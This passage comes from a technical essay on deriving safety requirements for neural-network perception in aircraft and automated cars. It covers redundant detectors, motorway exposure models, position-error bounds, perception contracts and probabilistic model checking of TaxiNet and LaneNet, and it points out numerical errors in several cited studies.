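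The aviation tradition is still right that a probability cannot replace careful development. A failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs, and the failure count is misleading if the developers chose poor test images or mislabelled them. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for learned components, which seems sensible.

Another option is to argue for safety without relying on a single probability. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, does this for a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Failure of this system could be catastrophic. Engineers have to support the claims that the requirements capture what the system should do, that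 the network meets them, and that anything in the network that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues recognize that requirements on a network cannot stop it from giving a wrong answer to a normal image, so they allow a later component to catch the error. This is an advantage over looking at recall alone. However, their example requirements have the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway without limiting the error in that angle. Engineers would still have to derive that limit from how much error the aircraft can tolerate.

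### A second detector

Pai's system has a single channel, so the failure of any element in it disables the warning. Adding a second detector can relax the requirement on the first. If the aircraft has two sign detectors and either can trigger the warning, the system misses a sign only when both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, each can miss 1.4% of signs, because 1.4% of 1.4% is about 2 in 10,000. The permissible miss rate per image doubles under Pai's formula, from 12.4% to about 25%.

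*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) applies this logic to a car. The second detector looks for images unlike the training data and can override the main component. A failure then occurs only if the main component's result is wrong or late and the second detector fails to override it. The analysis accounts for the two slowing each other down, but it assumes that their results are independent when both finish in time. Engineers would need to test that assumption on images that are hard for both.

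How the system combines the detectors matters as much as how many it has. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) use two networks to protect against wrong results. A monitor passes on a sign only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The researchers require the networks' bounding boxes to overlap by at least 32% of the area they cover together, a threshold low enough for the system to give a valid output more than 95% of the time.

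Such a comparison makes misreadings rarer, but the system also reports fewer signs. Suppose each network independently misses 1% of signs. If either can trigger the warning, the system misses 0.01% of signs. If both have to agree, it fails to report about 2%, twice as many as a single network, although in most of these cases the pilots would at least learn that the output was invalid.

In the 2023 study, Dmitriev and colleagues tried to keep the two networks from making the same errors. The networks have different designs, and different people programmed them in different languages. One was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. These differences allow the developers to build each network to level D while the system as a whole meets the stricter level C.

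EASA and Daedalean are more sceptical of a similar trade-off, in which a simple, well-tested monitor supervises a complex function and takes over when necessary. They think such a monitor should not lower the assurance level of a network and the processing around it. The monitor may have to be as complex as the network to recognize danger, and the fallback may not be safe. For example, an aircraft that stops on a runway can be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without helping it find more signs.

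### Causes that two detectors share

The multiplication at an AND gate is valid only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose a shared cause, such as snow on the sign, makes both miss 1 sign in 1,000. The system then misses at least 1 in 1,000, five times Pai's budget, even if both detectors catch every other sign. A third detector with the same weakness would not help.

Networks with different designs can still fail for the same reasons. In the 2023 system of Dmitriev and colleagues, the data requirements for both networks list the same three airports and the same kinds of weather, so a situation missing from that list could be missing from both sets of training images. Both networks also depend on a forward-facing camera, and dirt on its lens could cause errors in both at once. Testing both on the same difficult images would show how often they fail together, which cannot be determined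 from their separate recall figures.

Paul and colleagues give their system three cameras, each connected to its own network. This protects against one dirty lens, but darkness affects all three cameras at once. The network they consider has an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under an overcast sky. Its typical error is therefore a little more than twice as large at night. The aircraft's flight computer has to report a failure when all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the three networks make similar errors in the dark, their results will agree, and this check will not detect the problem.

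### A person as the backup

In many systems the other detector is a person, and the required rigour depends on that person's role. In the 2023 study by Dmitriev and colleagues, a sign detector can have level D if it only informs pilots, who keep watching for themselves. It needs level C if it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and level B or A if it steers an aircraft without a pilot.

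*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes the same point about AI models that help researchers spot hazards in a laboratory. A benchmark had rated such models unsafe because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that this would matter most if a model were used alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a model independently detects 70%, both miss 20% × 30%, or 6%, of hazards. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, the model reduces the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

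These figures are illustrative and, like the calculation for two networks, assume that errors are independent. Radpour expects human and AI errors to be only weakly related, since a model does not get tired, but warns that they become correlated when people defer to the model uncritically. In the extreme case, the researcher stops looking and acts only on the model's warnings, so the two together miss 30% of hazards, more than the 20% that the researcher would have missed alone. Even if the researcher acts on every correct warning, the model reduces missed hazards only if the researcher still notices more than a third of those that the model misses.

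Pilots' reliance on the warning could also undermine the target in Pai's example. If years of reliable warnings lead pilots to look less carefully for the signs, each sign the component misses becomes more dangerous, and losing the alert may no longer be a minor failure. The budget of 2 in 10,000 would then be too generous.

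## Traffic recordings: how often an error meets a dangerous situation

Pai could state the sign detector's exposure directly, because an average flight encounters two No Entry signs. Motorway driving has no similar event to count. A car's detector produces results several times a second, and most of the time a missed vehicle would be too far away, or moving too fast, for the car to hit it. To turn a limit on crashes into a limit on misses, engineers need to know for what fraction of driving time a missed vehicle would be close enough and slow enough to hit.

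Some engineers assume a figure for how many safety-critical decisions a car makes per hour, which nobody has counted. Doubling that figure halves the permitted error rate. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, starts from the US rate of 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. Lala supposes that a car makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions, such as whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person, and 100 an hour in city traffic, at night or in bad weather. To match human drivers, the car may then overlook a real danger in at most one of 18 million decisions in good conditions and one of 180 million in bad ones. Lala thinks drivers in difficult conditions probably make a critical decision every few seconds, which would tighten the limit roughly tenfold again.

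Recordings of real traffic can be used to count how often an error meets a dangerous situation. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) did this for German motorways in *MTBF Model for AVs*. MTBF stands for "mean time between failures", and a failure here is a collision.

### Which errors and which situations count

Oboril and colleagues separate errors by whether they make a scene look more or less dangerous than it is. False alarms make it look more dangerous, while missing a vehicle or placing it too far away makes it look less dangerous. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes what the car's planning software decides, so that the car brakes hard for no reason or fails to brake hard when it should. A safety-relevant error is severe if the resulting collision could seriously injure or kill someone. As a first estimate, they set the threshold for a severe error at a speed difference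 of 30 km/h between the two vehicles at impact.

For a car following another, engineers can check for a safety-relevant miss by comparing three distances:

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

A vehicle that the detector misses counts as infinitely far away. The required distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the gap a car needs to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

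A traffic situation is "potentially dangerous" if an error in it will cause a collision. Missing the vehicle ahead does no harm while that vehicle is pulling away. If errors and dangerous situations are independent, the crash rate is a simple product:

crash rate = rate of severe errors × share of time in dangerous situations

Engineers can calculate this separately for misses and false alarms, and for different roads and speeds, then add up the results. The formula leaves out planning mistakes because Oboril and colleagues expect RSS to prevent them as long as the car perceives its surroundings correctly.

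### How often people crash on German motorways

Oboril and colleagues base their target on human drivers. They count 19,980 accidents on German motorways in 2019, which they describe as accidents with severe or fatal injuries. Vehicles drove 252.8 billion kilometres on these motorways that year. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about 2.5 billion hours, or one accident per 130,000 hours.

The official statistics do not support that description. According to Destatis' *Verkehrsunfälle* (2020), the 19,976 motorway accidents with injuries that year killed 356 people, put 5,835 in hospital for at least a day and slightly injured 26,073. Every severe accident kills or seriously injures at least one person, so there were at most 6,191. People therefore drive at least 408,000 hours on German motorways per severe accident. A car that had one every 130,000 hours would have severe accidents more than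 three times as often as the drivers it was meant to match.

The baseline also includes every kind of accident, whereas the model as applied here considers only missed vehicles in the car's own lane. In the Destatis figures for all roads outside towns, including motorways, collisions with a vehicle that was driving ahead or waiting make up about a quarter of injury accidents (22,789 of 92,494). The detector should be allowed only a share of the human accident rate, so that some of it is left for accidents caused by bad lane changes, planning mistakes or broken hardware.

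### Counting dangerous moments from the air

The exposure figures come from drone video in *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), which covers stretches of about 420 metres at six motorway sites near Cologne. The 16.5 hours of video show 110,000 vehicles, which drove for a total of 447 hours. From above, no vehicle hides another, and drivers hardly notice a drone more than 100 metres up, so they behave as usual. Software located the middle of each vehicle with an average error below 3 centimetres, so the gaps and speed differences are much more accurate than a car's own sensors would give.

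Oboril and colleagues use recorded driving at speeds between 80 and 180 km/h. They count a moment as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car behind could reach it in less than five seconds. They assume the car behind accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so a moment also counts as dangerous when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed with a gap below 25 metres.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
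|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | | 19.9% |

The exposure factor is the total, 0.199. (The paper's text gives 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, but its results follow from 0.199.) Under the model, one severe miss in five leads to a crash. A target of one crash per 100,000 hours, which Oboril and colleagues treat as roughly human performance, gives:

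1 in 100,000 hours ÷ 0.199 = 5 severe misses in 100,000 hours

With 408,000 hours between severe accidents, the limit falls to 1.2 misses per 100,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues suggest that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times better than people, with one crash per 1 million or 10 million hours. The limit would then be 5 severe misses per 1 million hours or per 10 million hours, respectively.

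### A detector that crashes every 25 minutes

The formula can also give a crash rate from a detector's misses. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, an academic detector that uses laser scans, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the company Lyft. The detector, which has a recall of about 90%, made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total.

Seventeen frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour. The paper gives the unit as "errors/second", but its reported result of a crash about every 0.4 hours fits the hourly rate. To reach the limit of 5 in 100,000 hours, the detector would have to produce severe misses about 240,000 times less often.

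Oboril and colleagues offer this as a demonstration, and expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do far better. The calculation is also pessimistic about the detector's performance. The Lyft data lack detailed speeds, so the researchers assume that every missed vehicle is standing still and that the car approaches at the speed limit. They then multiply the result by the share of time that cars near Cologne spent close behind traffic that was mostly moving. Some misses would be severe only if the vehicle ahead were stationary, and those should be multiplied by the much smaller chance of meeting a stationary vehicle. The researchers suggest treating stationary obstacles as a separate branch.

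### Long and short misses

A dangerous situation is defined as one in which an error always ends in a crash. The situations in the table are milder. A car 24 metres behind another at the same speed would have to accelerate for almost five seconds to hit it, and a detector that loses the car ahead for a fifth of a second will not cause that. In this respect, the exposure of 19.9% is too high and the limit on misses is too strict.

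Oboril and colleagues also count every frame as a new event, although successive frames tend to share their errors. The Lyft recordings contain five frames a second. At ten, the same three misses would fill about 34 frames, and the calculated time between crashes would halve with no change in the detector. Counting each miss as one event gives a crash every 2.3 hours instead of every 25 minutes.

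Counting events is better but still leaves out how long they last. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once a minute and lasts 12 seconds, a fifth of the time. A momentary miss has a 20% chance of occurring during one. A 10-second miss has a 37% chance of overlapping one, because it can begin while the road is clear and continue until the vehicle ahead brakes. Oboril and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to include duration in later work.

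The car's behavior after a miss can matter even more. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models driving software and safety monitors that can cope with some hazards that perception has missed or noticed late. In some of its experiments, the software's failure rate is 0.001 after a perception failure, compared with 0.000001 when perception is correct and on time. The car's safety depended mainly on the software's failure rate and hardly at all on the other parameters.

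This result depends on the assumed 0.001 probability that a perception failure ends in a crash. Suppose perception fails on one hazard in 10,000. At that probability, misses cause one crash per 10 million hazards, and the software's own mistakes cause ten times as many. If every miss ends in a crash, as in the motorway model, misses cause a hundred times as many crashes as the software's mistakes. Traffic recordings cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, because they contain no automated car that has just missed a hazard.

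### Limits that depend on distance

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the five-second rule with a simulation. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448.) They take pairs of vehicles from the highD recordings, let RSS control the rear vehicle, and prevent that vehicle from detecting the one in front for a set time. They record which pairs collide and how far apart the vehicles were. Collisions are most common when the gap is between 25 and 50 metres.

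The researchers then look for a set of limits, one for each range of distance, that together keep the crash rate within the target:

sum over all distances of (permitted miss rate × share of situations in which a miss causes a crash) ≤ target

Many sets of limits satisfy this. They choose the one that would need the least testing, and require the limits to rise with distance. Demonstrating a rate takes an amount of driving roughly proportional to one divided by that rate. If this is the only cost, the cheapest division makes each limit proportional to one over the square root of the exposure, so a range with a hundredth of the exposure gets a limit ten times as loose. For misses that last one second, their limits are:

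| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Misses permitted per million hours | Hours per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 m | 5.1 | 197,000 |
| 25–50 m | 5.9 | 170,000 |
| 50–75 m | 26 | 38,000 |
| 75–100 m | 82 | 12,000 |
| 100–125 m | 207 | 4,800 |
| 125–150 m | 465 | 2,200 |
| 150–175 m | 748 | 1,300 |
| 175–200 m | 1,560 | 640 |

The limit is about 300 times looser at the longest distances than at the shortest. This suits real sensors, which miss distant objects more often. A single limit for all distances would force developers to spend most of their effort on distant vehicles that the car has plenty of time to detect later.

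The absolute numbers are less convincing than the pattern. Yu and colleagues use a target of 6.8 in 10 million hours, taken from an earlier thesis that based it on the US accident rate. The same thesis gives 1.5 in 10 million for German motorways. Official figures for 2019 imply a similar death rate (356 deaths in 2.5 billion hours), so the target seems to count deaths. Since the traffic data are German, the German target would be the natural choice, and it would divide every limit in the table by about 4.5. However, their general formula also includes the chance that nobody can avert the crash and the chance that it causes harm of the relevant severity. They leave both out of the final calculation, which in effect treats every collision as fatal and makes the limits too strict.

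The limits also depend on how the car drives. Yu and colleagues tested three driving models on 334 recordings of close cut-ins on Chinese motorways. RSS and a model that imitates gradual human braking avoided every collision. The third model, the "competent and careful driver" of a UN regulation, collided in three cases even though it had perfect information. A car that reacts sooner or more strongly can tolerate more misses, so a requirement derived for one planner does not carry over to another.

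### Errors in position and speed

A detector can also find a vehicle and put it in the wrong place. For these errors, Yu and colleagues limit the size instead of the rate. They consider a car at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h, for which RSS requires a gap of 109 metres. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the real gap is shorter than the perceived one by some distance, the car behind runs out of road by that distance and hits the other, which has already stopped, at a speed of:

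impact speed = √(2 × 6 m/s² × missing distance)

They accept collisions with a speed difference of up to 50 km/h, so they limit the position error to 17 metres, which gives an impact at 51 km/h. A detector that meets this limit can therefore still cause a serious crash. With the 30 km/h threshold that Oboril and colleagues use for severe injuries, the permitted error would be about 6 metres. If no collision is acceptable in this worst case, the permitted error is zero, because RSS leaves no spare distance.

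Yu and colleagues also limit the error in the other vehicle's speed to 10 km/h, so that its effect never exceeds that of a 17-metre position error. Either limit alone uses up the whole allowance. In the example, overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 10 km/h shortens the gap by about 11 metres. This error and a 17-metre position error together would raise the impact speed to about 66 km/h. Developers who expect both errors at once need to divide the allowance between them.

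### Dividing a limit between sensors

The limits so far apply to the car's final list of nearby objects. Software called a tracker often builds this list by combining detections from a camera and a laser scanner. Yu and colleagues divide the limit between the two sensors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Each player gets the average of what it adds to all the groups it could join.

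Here the players are the misses, false alarms and box accuracy of each sensor's detector, and the joint result is the tracker's miss rate. The researchers replace part of the detectors' output with the correct answers, observe how the tracker improves, and fit a linear formula to the results, in which box accuracy matters 25 times as much for the laser scanner as for the camera. They then search for the least demanding set of requirements that should bring the tracker within the limit for 25 to 50 metres. Under these requirements, the camera's detector may miss up to 9.7% of objects and the laser scanner's up to 3.5%.

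This step has a units error. The limit is 5.9 misses per million hours, but the formula predicts the share of objects the tracker misses, which was 4.8% at the start. Even with matching units, a straight line fitted to miss rates of a few per cent is unlikely to be accurate to a few in a million.

The same mistake affects the final check. Yu and colleagues created 1,000 versions of their test data with errors that satisfy the new requirements, and ran the tracker on the 5,793 frames of each version. It missed one frame in each of 65 versions and two frames in each of 12. They report a miss rate of 1.38 in 10,000 frames and conclude that the tracker meets its limit. Their counts give 89 missed frames out of 5.8 million, or about 1.5 in 100,000. Both figures are larger than 5.9 in a million, but that limit is per hour and these rates are per frame. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1.5 in 100,000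 means a missed frame about every two hours, compared with a limit of one per 170,000 hours.

The tracker may be better than this comparison suggests, because the limit applies to one-second misses and a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. But the test was too short to confirm the limit. Its 5,793 frames cover less than ten minutes of driving, which the researchers replayed with different artificial errors.

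### Rain, and other reasons why errors meet danger

Multiplying a miss rate by an exposure is correct only if misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Rain makes this doubtful because it can both blind sensors and lengthen braking distances. Suppose it rains for a tenth of the driving time, and rain doubles the share of dangerous moments and makes misses ten times as frequent. The real crash rate is then 39% higher than the product of the two averages.

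A link between misses and danger could raise the motorway model's crash rate at most fivefold, because the model already treats a fifth of all severe misses as crashes. The error can be larger when the dangerous situation is defined more narrowly. If the situation is a stationary car behind a bend, and it occupies one moment in 10,000, such a link could make the product wrong by a factor of up to 10,000.

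The three-factor formula of Salay and colleagues avoids this assumption. It is the better method, but it requires sensor recordings from the dangerous situations, which drone footage of traffic does not provide. The highD data also cannot show how rain changes the exposure, because Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

The data are limited in other ways too. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added, and concluded that highD does not represent German motorway driving well enough. The dataset has many vehicles but only 60 recordings from six places, and vehicles in the same recording share traffic conditions. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that highD contains mostly fast traffic, while the UN rules for automated lane keeping then applied only up to 60 km/h.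 Engineers would need other recordings for a car that drives itself in traffic jams.

### People drive differently from automated cars

The recordings measure how often people get into dangerous situations, and an automated car may do so more or less often. About 87% of the exposure in the motorway model comes from following another vehicle closely at a steady speed. RSS, with the settings of Yu and colleagues, requires a gap of about 33 metres when both cars travel at 100 km/h, so a car that obeys it would rarely close the gap to less than 25 metres itself. If all this close following disappeared, the exposure would fall from 19.9% to 2.6%, and the car could have almost eight times as many severe misses for the same crash rate.

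The real gain would be smaller, because other drivers may cut into the larger gap and a car that no longer detects the vehicle ahead will not keep its distance from it. Still, human tailgating clearly inflates the exposure. In the simulation of Yu and colleagues, some of the highD pairs collided even when the car behind missed nothing, because it started out closer than RSS could handle. A better detector would not prevent these crashes, which reflect how the recorded person was driving. Developers could correct for this by recording their own automated cars in traffic and replacing the human figures as data accumulate.

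### False alarms

A detector that reports a vehicle directly ahead in every frame would meet every limit on misses in this section, but the car would be useless and dangerous to anyone behind it. Oboril and colleagues include false alarms in their general formula but leave them out of the calculation. They find that in the highD traffic, a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it causes hard braking for more than a second. At 130 km/h, one second of false braking leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. Yu and colleagues also leave false alarms out because they consider the risk low, and Lala treats them as a problem of ride comfort.

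The risk is low only if long false alarms are rare. If another vehicle follows within 20 metres 1% of the time, and a one-second false alarm always causes a severe crash when it does, then one false alarm of that length per 1,000 hours would cause one severe crash per 100,000 hours. That would reach the target crash rate even without any missed detections. Leaving out false alarms also distorts how the requirements are divided between sensors. The requirements of Yu and colleagues permit false-alarm rates of 74% for the camera's detector and 68% for the laser scanner's, because false alarms hardly affect how many vehicles the tracker misses. Developers need a separate limit for false alarms, and they can estimate the exposure for it by counting how often another vehicle is close behind in the same recordings.

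## Mathematical proof: how much error a controller can tolerate

Yu and colleagues limited position errors to 17 metres, but this still allowed a crash at 51 km/h. A stricter approach permits only errors that cannot cause a crash. Engineers find every estimate for which the controller still acts safely, and require the component's estimates to stay within that set. If they always do, the engineers need neither an error rate nor an exposure figure.

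### A braking car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs:

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The controller reacts when the perceived distance falls to 30 metres. If the component overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the obstacle is really 27 metres away at that moment, and the car stops with 75 centimetres to spare. The largest tolerable overestimate is 3.75 metres. An underestimate only makes the car brake early.

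This limit matters only near the braking point. Overestimating a distance of 100 metres by 20 metres changes nothing, because the car would not brake yet. The component may miss the obstacle completely at first, as long as it reports a distance of 30 metres or less by the time the real distance is 26.25 metres.

The tolerable error depends on the car's speed, braking and timing. At 16 metres a second, it shrinks to 0.67 metres. At the original speed, it is zero if a wet road reduces the braking to 5 metres per second squared. At the original speed and braking, a car that makes ten estimates a second travels 1.5 metres between them and may react that much later, which leaves a tolerance of 2.25 metres. Developers can increase the tolerance by making the car react at a greater distance. A car that reacts at a perceived 35 metres tolerates an overestimate of 8.75 metres, before allowing for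 this delay, but it will brake unnecessarily more often.

### Safe estimates in a closed loop

The braking car makes one decision. A car that keeps itself in a lane steers many times a second, and each steering command changes what its camera will see next. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write this closed loop as:

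next state = f(state, g(h(s(state, environment))))

The state is the car's position and heading. The camera, s, turns the state and the environment (such as the light and the type of road) into an image. The network, h, turns the image into an estimate of where the car is in its lane. The controller, g, turns the estimate into a steering angle, and f describes how the car then moves.

Engineers can write down f and g, but not a formula for how every road looks in every light. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a set of permitted estimates for each state. They then look for sets that satisfy this condition:

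if the state is in I and the estimate is in the permitted set, the next state is also in I

Here I is an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves once inside. If the car starts in I and every state in I is safe, the car stays safe however long it drives.

A system that Boeing is developing to steer aircraft along taxiways makes a small example. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide the distance into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right, which makes nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each with one of three commands: turn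 left, go straight or turn right. Working backwards from the unsafe states, an algorithm finds the estimates that are safe in each position the aircraft can reach:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Safe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left or right | Go straight or turn back | 6 of 9 |
| Left or right side, straight | Go straight or turn towards the centre | 6 of 9 |
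| Left or right side, pointing at the near edge | Turn towards the centre | 3 of 9 |

An estimate affects the aircraft only through the command it produces. An aircraft on the right side that points right has to turn left, and three estimates produce that command, although only one of them is correct. A network could meet this requirement even if it were wrong about every image, while one that was right about 99% of images could violate it if its errors came at the edge of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner is using these sets to help work out requirements for the network.

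### What the proof covers

Real positions and headings vary continuously, so Hsieh and colleagues need a way to describe the safe estimates without listing them. They study a simulated electric car that uses a network called LaneNet to follow a straight lane 4 metres wide. They consider positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees off the lane's direction, and divide these into 40, 80 or 160 cells.

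For each cell, they run the network on at least 300 simulated images and fit a linear formula to its estimates. The formula captures any consistent bias, such as placing the car too far to the left. They then use an optimization program to find the invariant-breaking estimate closest to the fitted value, and permit every estimate closer than that. Finally, they run a program checker on the controller's code to confirm that the permitted estimates preserve the invariant there too.

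Hsieh and colleagues proved that any permitted estimate preserves the invariant, for a car that moves as their equations describe. They can only measure how often the network's estimates are permitted. When they used the smallest cells, more than 90% of test estimates were permitted in several cells, but almost none were in others. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities of safety, because they spread their test images evenly over positions and environments, and a car in real driving does not encounter these evenly.

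The cells with the worst results include those where the car is safest, centred and pointing straight ahead. The invariant requires that the car's tracking error, a combination of its distance from the centre and its heading error, never increases. When the tracking error is zero, any steering mistake increases it, so the tolerable error is also zero, even though the car is 2 metres from the edge of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues tried two other definitions of the tracking error, which moved the region of zero tolerance but did not remove it. A farm robot that steers between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

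A worst-case bound can therefore be impossible to meet because of how the engineers chose to prove safety, even where there is little danger. Passing a tolerance of zero on to the network's developers as a requirement would be a mistake. A proof that let the car drift a little around the centre would probably allow larger errors near the centre.

### From a set to a rate

No real network always stays within the permitted set. But if the car is safe whenever it does, every crash requires at least one estimate outside the set:

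crash rate ≤ rate of estimates outside the set

This holds even if successive errors are correlated. At ten estimates a second, a car makes 36 billion estimates in a million hours. Keeping all but 1 in 36 billion estimates inside the set would guarantee at most one crash in that time. A network that stays inside the set for 90% of images falls far short of this, and no practical test could confirm that a network meets it.

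The bound is demanding because it counts every estimate outside the set as a crash. But one bad steering command may move the car only a few centimetres, and the next may correct it. To account for these recoveries, engineers need to know which wrong estimates the network gives and how often.

### Replacing the network with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, collect this information for TaxiNet. They run the network on 11,108 images and count how often it gives each answer. The result is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for the aircraft's heading:

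| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centre line, now in five classes. The two tables replace the camera and the network in the closed loop. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

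The first two steps are simple enough to calculate by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. According to the tables, there is a 26.6% chance that the first command is a needless right turn, mostly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, there is a 3.7% chance that the next command is another right turn, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of about 1% within two commands.

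The network's overall accuracy for headings is 70%, but this failure depends mostly on two entries in the table. The network reports 10.7% of right headings as left, and halving that rate would halve the probability of failure, while eliminating every error on left headings would barely change it. Developers could therefore set a separate limit for each type of confusion, which a single accuracy figure does not allow.

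The absolute probability is much less reliable. In this model, one command turns the aircraft from straight ahead to a heading more than 11.66 degrees off, and a second takes it out of bounds. A real aircraft would turn gradually, so the network would have more chances to correct itself. The model also draws a new error at every step, as if successive images were independent.

Rare errors cause another problem. The network never reported a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700 (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they left out errors they had never observed, and the calculation became too slow beyond four steps.

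### Separate tables for light and dark

Like a benchmark score, a confusion matrix can hide a dangerous condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separate the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculate the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

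| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Both sets of images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure combines day and night, but the probability would be a tenth as high at an airport that used the system only in bright light, and almost twice as high at one that used it in the dark. Restricting the operating domain to daylight would improve safety more than a modest increase in the network's average accuracy.

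Watson and colleagues warn that their models are coarse and that readers should not take the high probabilities literally. The comparison between conditions is more useful than any single probability. Even 3.0% in 40 steps would be far too high for an aircraft, but the calculation allows one start in ten to be anywhere on the taxiway, which may account for part of that figure.

### Working back to the confusion matrix

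So far, the calculation runs from the network's errors to the probability of failure, but setting a requirement means running it in reverse. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an example simple enough to reverse by hand. A car drives along a road divided into 65 cells and has to stop just before cell 57 if a pedestrian is on the pavement there. At every step, a classifier reports a pedestrian, some other object or an empty pavement. The car slows down for a pedestrian or an object, speeds up for an empty pavement, and makes the final stop only for a pedestrian.

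The classifier recognizes the pedestrian with probability 10/15. It reports an object with probability 2/15 and an empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 cells per step has just enough road to stop. It must slow down nine times in a row and then recognize the pedestrian on the tenth step:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

Although the classifier recognizes pedestrians two-thirds of the time, the car stops for only 9% of them. (The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high.)

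Suppose the car has to stop for 99% of pedestrians. If the classifier reports every pedestrian it misses as empty pavement, it must be right ten times in a row, which takes a recall of 99.9%. If it reports every pedestrian it misses as some other object, the car still slows down in time, and a recall of 99% is enough. The permitted miss rate is ten times higher in the second case, so developers who specify only recall have to assume the worse kind of miss.

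Badithela and colleagues find that settings with higher recall and lower precision make the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there. They conclude that maximizing precision or recall alone cannot satisfy all the requirements. Their model uses the same error probabilities at every distance, whereas a real classifier should make fewer errors as the car gets closer.

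*Pacti* (2023), a software tool for reasoning about the parts of a system, automates the backward step. Engineers specify the required probability that the whole system behaves correctly, and the tool helps them calculate bounds on the entries of the detector's confusion matrix. They can then test the detector against these bounds without simulating the whole vehicle. This is close to the step missing from EASA's outline, but its reliability is limited by the quality of the vehicle model and the test images.

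### Correcting the estimates while driving

Researchers now call a set of permitted estimates a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. The network's estimates must always lie within the set (conformance), and every estimate in the set must keep the system safe (correctness). Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of motion, but they have to test conformance.

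Miao and colleagues use the idea to correct estimates during the drive. Their software works out which real situations could have produced an estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. In the braking example, if the component may overestimate distances by up to 10 metres, the car would treat an estimate of 40 metres as 30. It would then brake in time despite errors well beyond the original 3.75 metres.

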